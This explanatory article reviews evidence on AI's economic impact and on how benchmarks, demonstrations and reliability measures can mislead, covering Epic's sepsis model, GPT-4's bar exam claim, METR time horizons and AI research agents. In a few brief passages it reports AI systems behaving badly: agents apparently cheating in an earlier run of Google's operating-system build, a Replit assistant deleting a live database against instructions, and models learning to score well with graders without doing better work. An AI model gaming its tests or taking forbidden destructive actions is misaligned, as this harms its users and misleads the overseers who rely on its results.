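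*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the college majors most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. These declines are large, but they don't contradict the Danish results, because new graduates are a small part of the workforce and the Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs. However, software-related majors usually rank high on measures of exposure to AI, and technology companies were also cutting back after their pandemic hiring, so it is difficult to separate the effect of AI from the effect of those cutbacks.

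Call centers are a better test in one respect, since chatbots are built to answer routine questions. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), estimated that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centers found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

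A fall of about 5 percent in nearly three years is modest for a job that many people expected to be among the first to disappear. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, because companies have also been moving customer service to websites and apps for years. In the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centers, the industry association told The Straits Times that its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both figures can be right, since the association also counts companies that do other kinds of office work for foreign clients.

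## Why can demonstrations and benchmark scores mislead?

AI systems' benchmark scores have risen much faster than their measured effect on the economy. Slow adoption explains part of this gap, but the scores can also overstate what a system can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their systems for a particular test. A company can therefore report a score accurately and still give customers a false idea of what its product will do for them.

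### How accurate results create false impressions

People tend to share their best results. Suppose an agent completes a job one time in ten. Someone who runs it ten times has a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a video of that success would look like a video of an agent that never fails. Striking stories also lose their context as they spread. In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, wrote that the coding agent Claude Code had produced in an hour what Dogan's team built the year before. Willison (2026) also quotes Dogan's clarification that this was a toy version built on existing ideas.

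A demonstration may also depend on people the audience never sees, such as an engineer who restarts a stuck agent. But skeptics can be too quick to suspect hidden human help. According to a viral story, the start-up Builder.ai had faked its AI with 700 engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter that at first believed the story, later reported that the company had really built a code generator on top of Claude and other language models.

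Benchmark scores can also mislead when a system's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions. Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks and training data, did so for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks. On Mercor's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6 percent on the public tasks but 62.9 percent on the extended set. Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6 to 65.3 percent, and moved from last to first among five leading models. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone doesn't easily explain why some models lost twice as many points as others.

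Scoring can be too narrow as well. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test case about Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but did not mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. A grader who checked only the answer to Anna's question would give full marks, even though a good accountant would have warned her about the deadline.

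Benchmark scores can also mislead when they leave out cost. Developers can often raise a score by letting a model work longer or by running it many times and choosing the best answer. If a system needs $1,000 of computing to do a job that a person does for $100, its high score has little practical importance until computing gets cheaper. A test may also measure something other than the job, as with the bar exam.

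### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's alarm used a fairly simple statistical formula, not a language model, to calculate a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic developed and validated the formula with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

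Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This number is the chance that the alarm scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect alarm would get 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tried the alarm on records from their own hospital. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 percent. The alarm's area under the curve was only 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the cases, or 67 percent, even though it went off in 18 percent of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case, and people who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. The alarm also caught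 few cases that doctors had overlooked, flagging only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The discrepancy arose mainly because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated each one from the moment a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Epic's formula even used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, and the accuracy figure didn't reveal this help. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in another Michigan study, the alarm did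 no better than a coin toss when limited to data from before any treatment or tests.

Epic objected that the first study tested a hypothetical set-up with a low alert threshold and no adjustment to the local hospital (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The complaint about local adjustment is fair, since the alarm's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 0.47 to 0.83. But the low threshold can't explain why the alarm missed two thirds of the cases, because a lower threshold makes an alarm go off more often.

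The alarm did better in a trial with real users. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in the hospital. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* describes a five-month trial that assigned about 600 patients to standard care with or without the alerts. The hospital had first studied every step of its response to sepsis. A mediocre predictor can apparently still help if it prompts a well-organized staff to act, a benefit that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

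Epic released a revised model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, about as good as Epic had reported, and the new model outperformed the old one at every site. But false alarms remained a problem. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases over a whole stay, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

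### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had scored in about the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practice. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the claim is still a good example of how the choice of comparison can inflate a result.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam and got almost exactly the reported accuracy, about 76 percent. The percentile was the problem. It seems to have come from a chart for the February exam in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups:

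| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last result for the whole exam can be calculated from the one above it. GPT-4 beat 62 percent of first-time test takers, but about 31 percent of all first-time test takers scored below the usual pass mark. Excluding them leaves 69 of every 100 test takers, and GPT-4 beat 31 of those 69, or 45 percent. Martínez's summary gives 48 percent, but the calculation supports the lower figure.

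The essay scores are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam graded its essays by comparing them with sample answers, without the official grading guidelines, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Martínez also had to estimate how first-time test takers' scores were distributed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject the lower percentile.

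Even if the percentile were accurate, the exam might not measure the ability people take it to measure, which is a problem of construct validity. People who pass the bar exam have usually also learned to read a long file, follow instructions and notice when something doesn't make sense. The exam doesn't test all of these skills, and a language model can have the knowledge it does test without having them. Martínez adds that the exam covers general legal principles, not the law of any particular state, and that practicing lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. People also have to take the exam from memory, while a model has been trained on so much text that it is in effect taking an open-book test.

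Newer models score much higher. In Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), three general-purpose models each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice bar questions, a score of about 90 percent. Descrybe sells a competing product and had no reason to flatter them. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned grades from B+ to A+ when law professors gave it their final exams in spring 2026. OpenAI's claim about the top 10 percent would be far easier to defend for these models, but their scores still don't establish whether they can do a lawyer's job.

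### The $916 operating system

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt. According to Google's figures, repeated in MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), the 93 agents worked for 12 hours and called the Gemini 3.5 Flash model 15,314 times, at a cost of $916.92.

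In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined Google's account and found that the single prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google wrote that the final run had needed no further human guidance or corrections, but it didn't define either term. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, so the team added safeguards and started again. Google didn't report how many attempts it had made. The $916.92 presumably excludes the earlier attempts and the time people spent on the prompt.

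It is also unclear how much of the code was new. Students often write simple operating systems for their courses, and many examples are online. Google said the agents might have reproduced existing code, but reported no check for this. It published a short video and withheld the prompt, the code and the logs of what each agent did. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how well the operating system worked or whether the agents had copied its code.

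Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for stating the cost, which many other evaluations omit. They also think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Other evidence makes this believable, but Google's run adds little support because outsiders can't tell whether the agents got stuck, or who helped them, without the withheld logs.

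### Which jobs do benchmarks cover?

Most benchmarks concentrate on a few kinds of work. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with O*NET, a Labor Department database that divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each test item to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it. The benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5 percent of the total, and only 208 occupations had any covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

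The benchmarks cover at least one task in 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They test much of the work lawyers do, but almost none of the work done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

A gap in the map means that evidence is missing, not that AI fails at the task. Mercor excluded benchmarks that leading models had already mastered, so some tasks may look uncovered because AI is good at them. It also limited the number of benchmarks for each group of occupations, and it warns that any incomplete list will make coverage look too low. The coverage figure depends on how work is categorized, too. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that a different set of benchmarks covered 56.5 percent of work activities, probably because those categories are much broader than O*NET's individual tasks.

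O*NET also has gaps. Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from the database, according to *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026).

Mercor has a commercial interest in this result. Its *Frontier data for frontier AI* advertises benchmarks and training data and describes the top five AI labs as customers, so the company benefits if developers think they need more tests. The 29 benchmarks also include Mercor's own. But Mercor published the list and its method, so others can recount with a different selection.

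### What critics want from evaluations

Critics ask for independent replication, published costs, full logs and trials with real users. Replication showed that Epic's alarm was weak, but it also confirmed GPT-4's multiple-choice score, so the results don't always support the skeptics' case. Full logs would answer most of the questions about Google's operating system. Trials with real users are the best test of whether a product improves anyone's work or health, because they include the people who have to respond to its output.

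Rabanser and colleagues still see a use for demonstrations, because some tasks are too long and expensive to turn into a benchmark with hundreds of items. They call a careful study of one such task an "open-world evaluation" and want universities, nonprofits and governments to run more of these studies, with agreed rules about what to report.

These remedies have drawbacks. Wong and colleagues published the first multicenter test of Epic's revised model more than three years after its release, and AI companies now replace their models within months. A thorough trial may therefore describe a product that nobody uses any more. Publishing every prompt and test question also makes it easier for developers to train on them. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping some questions secret, but then outsiders have to trust the evaluators.

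### When tests understate ability

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice bar questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer them, and 79.5 percent when given clearer instructions and several worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. A short time limit or a small budget can also lower the score of an agent that needs hours to finish a job. Faulty questions lower the scores of the best systems too. If 5 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that gets every question right will score only 95 percent.

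A low score can also look worse than it is if nobody knows how people would do on the same tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, had 12 junior accountants do simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The study was small, covered four well-defined tasks and came from Mercor itself, but it shows that a model that scores 40 percent could already be doing as well as the people it might assist.

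Some results are very hard to inflate. When a computer checks a mathematical proof, it accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Lenient grading or a weak comparison group can't get a false theorem accepted, and a valid proof remains valid even if it took a thousand failed attempts. People mainly have to confirm that the theorem in the computer's language is the one they meant to prove. A computer-checked proof is therefore much stronger evidence of what AI can contribute at its best than any exam score. But it doesn't show how much a mathematician guided the work, what the failed attempts cost or how often the same system would succeed on other problems.

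## How reliable is AI on real work?

Failures matter more in most jobs than in the search for a proof, where one success is enough. A payroll department has to pay everyone the right amount every month, so software that is usually right isn't good enough. The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. It matters most for agents, because a long job gives them many chances to make a mistake.

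### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time, mistakes occur independently, and a single mistake ruins the job. The agent will complete about 90 percent of 10-step jobs but only about 37 percent of 100-step jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 80 percent of 100-step jobs, it would have to get nearly 99.8 percent of steps right. This is consistent with an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

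The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can correct its own mistakes. If the agent makes an error in 1 percent of steps but repairs 90 percent of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and it completes about 90 percent of 100-step jobs. If it repairs half of them, it completes about 61 percent. In general, the chance of success is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ, where *e* is the error rate per step, *c* is the share of errors repaired and *n* is the number of steps.

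AI agents can correct their mistakes well in programming, where they can run tests and see what broke. They do less well when nothing signals the mistake, as with a misjudged tone in a letter to a client. Some mistakes are also permanent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the qualities evaluators should test in agents that act on outside systems.

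Mistakes are also rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may get many steps wrong in one job and none in the next. If all of its mistakes fell in one job out of twenty, an agent that got the same 99 percent of steps right would complete 95 percent of its jobs. The 37 percent figure is therefore a good reason to be wary of long jobs, but it poorly predicts how often any particular agent will complete them.

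### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and three Princeton colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a date format changes or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
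- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules such as protecting personal data, and how much harm results.

They measure these with twelve metrics that are meant to be independent of accuracy. One measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its users know what to expect.

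Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings but hardly at all on open-ended tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of independent attempts, for example, is almost certain to succeed at least once in five tries but has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times.

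Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but they didn't consistently get better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Predicting specific failures would save people work, because a manager who knows that an agent is wrong one time in ten still has to check everything unless the agent can flag the doubtful cases.

The overall score depends on debatable choices. An agent loses points for taking a different route to the same correct answer, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers. Rabanser and colleagues accept that people may want to drop this penalty for creative work. They also keep safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic the rest of the time would otherwise look fine. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it is better evidence that accuracy and reliability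 can differ than of how reliable agents are now.

A newer test suggests that the problem persists even on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a chatbot gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, from one of Google's rivals, scored 92.4 percent. The standard is demanding, since a model that answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time will probably get it wrong at least once in a hundred tries. But a company that uses a chatbot to answer millions of customers' questions will see such errors every day.

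### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's time horizon combines ability and reliability in one number. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then estimate how an AI model's chance of success changes with that time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

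A model's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is much shorter than its 50 percent horizon because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

If GPT-5's risk of failure had been the same in every minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 44 minutes, or roughly a third of its 50 percent horizon. Its actual 80 percent horizon was lower, which suggests that GPT-5 failed some short tasks for reasons other than length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily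 beyond that. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizons of the best models are also very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit.

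The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the measured times humans take on the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. The choice of tasks affects the slope more. When METR expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

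### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. They also say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both resemble parts of a researcher's job that no program can mark.

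METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models have improved at this kind of work too, though the grades, which came from a few researchers, are too few to establish whether progress is as fast as in programming. Matt Putz, one of the authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he welcomed the more creative tests.

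The update supports a fast trend on verifiable tasks but doesn't show what that trend means for other work. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check each answer, but they have no such supply of graded research decisions. Whether this limit will last is a separate question from how reliable the systems are today.

### What OpenAI's researchers found

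Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on how well agents do the tasks that its own researchers give them. They are some of the best workplace data available, because the tasks came from real projects. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
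|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who relied on an average success rate would badly misjudge how reliable agents are at either job.

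OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's employees may be unusually fond of its products, but they are also expert users who complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment.

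An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work on a three-hour task. At a 46 percent success rate, the agent saves an average of 83 minutes per task, or about an hour after subtracting the researcher's 20 minutes. The gain disappears if the researcher needs two hours to check the work, or if an undetected error ruins a later experiment.

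### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on November 21, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks AI can complete in a real workplace. He supports this with the OpenAI figures and similar data from Google.

Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Forecasters convert that number into a METR-style time horizon to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. At 80 percent success, the estimates for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* did worse, with ratios above 110. For the best models available on September 1, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times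 OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If success falls with task length along the same kind of curve that METR uses, the two rows of OpenAI's data imply these horizons:

| Implied workplace horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
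| At 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October 80 percent figure is close to Naam's. The table also supports his claim that the internal 80 percent horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasters expected. The 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. Agents apparently became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But two success rates are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80 percent estimates extend that curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

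#### The index

Naam lists three objections to his argument. The first is the choice of index. The conversion from ECI to time horizons is least certain for the newest models, whose horizons METR can hardly measure. The choice of comparison also matters a lot, since Naam's two ratios for OpenAI differ by a factor of four.

Fithian found that length had little effect on the difficulty of METR's tasks in the range that includes the workplace horizons of 9 to 16 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement in reliability could lengthen the 80 percent horizon several times over, and Naam's ratio of 33 would exaggerate how much better the agents have to become. His basic point still holds, because OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, as Newsroom America reports, and this finding doesn't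 depend on the index.

#### Anthropic's possible lead

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best AI can do. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure can't be converted into a success rate like OpenAI's. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

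Even so, this objection can't explain the factor of 33, because Naam calculated it by comparing estimates and workplace results for matching models. It could explain part of the larger ratios for the best models available. A 33-fold lead would also be very large, since it equals about five doublings and would put Anthropic about 18 months ahead of its competitors at METR's rate.

#### Tasks that no one could complete

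The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR builds its tests from tasks that have a solution, but real research includes ideas that don't work, requests that lack essential information and bugs that turn out to be in somebody else's software. An agent that fails at these may be no worse than a person.

Impossible tasks have an especially large effect on the 80 percent horizon. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80 percent of the time. If a quarter of the tasks in both of OpenAI's October groups were impossible, agents would have completed 61 percent of the feasible tasks in the shorter group and 47 percent in the longer one. The implied 80 percent horizon for feasible tasks would rise from 16 minutes to almost an hour. That would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 9, which is still a large gap. Nobody has published the share of impossible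 tasks, and a quarter may be too high.

#### Which tasks people delegate

Researchers' choices about which tasks to give an agent affect all of these comparisons. If they delegate only work that suits the agent, its success rate will be higher than on the whole job. If they assign harder tasks as models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models improve. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may have affected its figures, and nobody knows in which direction. When an agent must finish without help, a task also counts as a failure even if one sentence from the researcher would have fixed it.

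Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a bad estimate of what an agent can do unsupervised at work. His factor of 33 is much less certain, and part of it reflects differences between the tasks. His figures also don't show that progress at work is slow in every respect, since the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

### Tests with assigned tasks

Researchers can avoid the delegation problem by deciding at random which tasks people may use AI for. METR did this in an early 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

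The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested early-2025 tools on people who needed little help with their own projects. Its finding about misplaced confidence is still a good reason to be careful with surveys where workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

Unlike the first trial, METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI saved time. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though neither result clearly differed from zero. METR considered the figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI for. Random assignment could not correct for these choices, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

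The Remote Labor Index avoids this by giving agents a fixed set of paid projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. That score is a useful 2025 baseline, but a poor estimate of what agents can do after a year in which their success on OpenAI's longer tasks more than doubled. Partly finished work also earns no credit, so an agent that saved a freelancer half a day on every project could still score zero.

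## Will open-ended work stay out of AI's reach?

AI systems are clearly worse at open-ended work than at work a computer can check, but it is much less clear whether this will last. Researchers have studied the question most closely in AI research itself. If agents can't choose promising directions or recognize dead ends, recursive self-improvement will keep depending on people.

### Why automatic checking helps

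Developers train models to solve hard problems partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to write software, the grader can run tests on the code, which costs almost nothing.

An agent that needs ten minutes to write and test a program can make 864 scored attempts in the six days another agent spends on one research project. The research project yields a single score, which doesn't show which of the agent's many decisions helped. Developers can run thousands of copies of either agent at once, but each research score still takes far more computing time.

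People also disagree about what good research is. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such decisions would learn the reviewers' quirks along with their standards. Grading with a language model is cheaper, but the model being trained may learn to score well without doing better research.

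Taste and strategy are even harder to train. Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It may take years to see that a research direction was good, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced. A company likewise carries out only one of the strategies it considers, and luck affects the outcome.

In their November essay, Kapoor and colleagues write that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid. They have fairly good evidence for a chasm but much weaker evidence that it is growing.

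### Two unpublished research questions

Much of that evidence comes from CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the "personas", or characters, that a language model can take on, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it was prepared for.

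For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate computing budget, and internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the paper as reviewers.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

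The original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that the kind of detector it was trying to build could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

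AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults in the agents' drafts. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The AI reviews suggest that developers might be able to train better AI researchers by using models as graders, if models can judge research better than they can do it. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two bad papers, so they couldn't tell whether the agents' internal reviewer recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

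Most of the same failures appeared when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, so the result doesn't depend on a single model or set of tools. But two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the team, as they acknowledge, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

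The experiment also lacked a human comparison. The original papers took months, and nobody gave other researchers the same question and six days to answer it. Many people would probably have failed too. Still, the agent left half its budget unused, so a lack of resources can't fully explain its failure.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI training, and no internet access.

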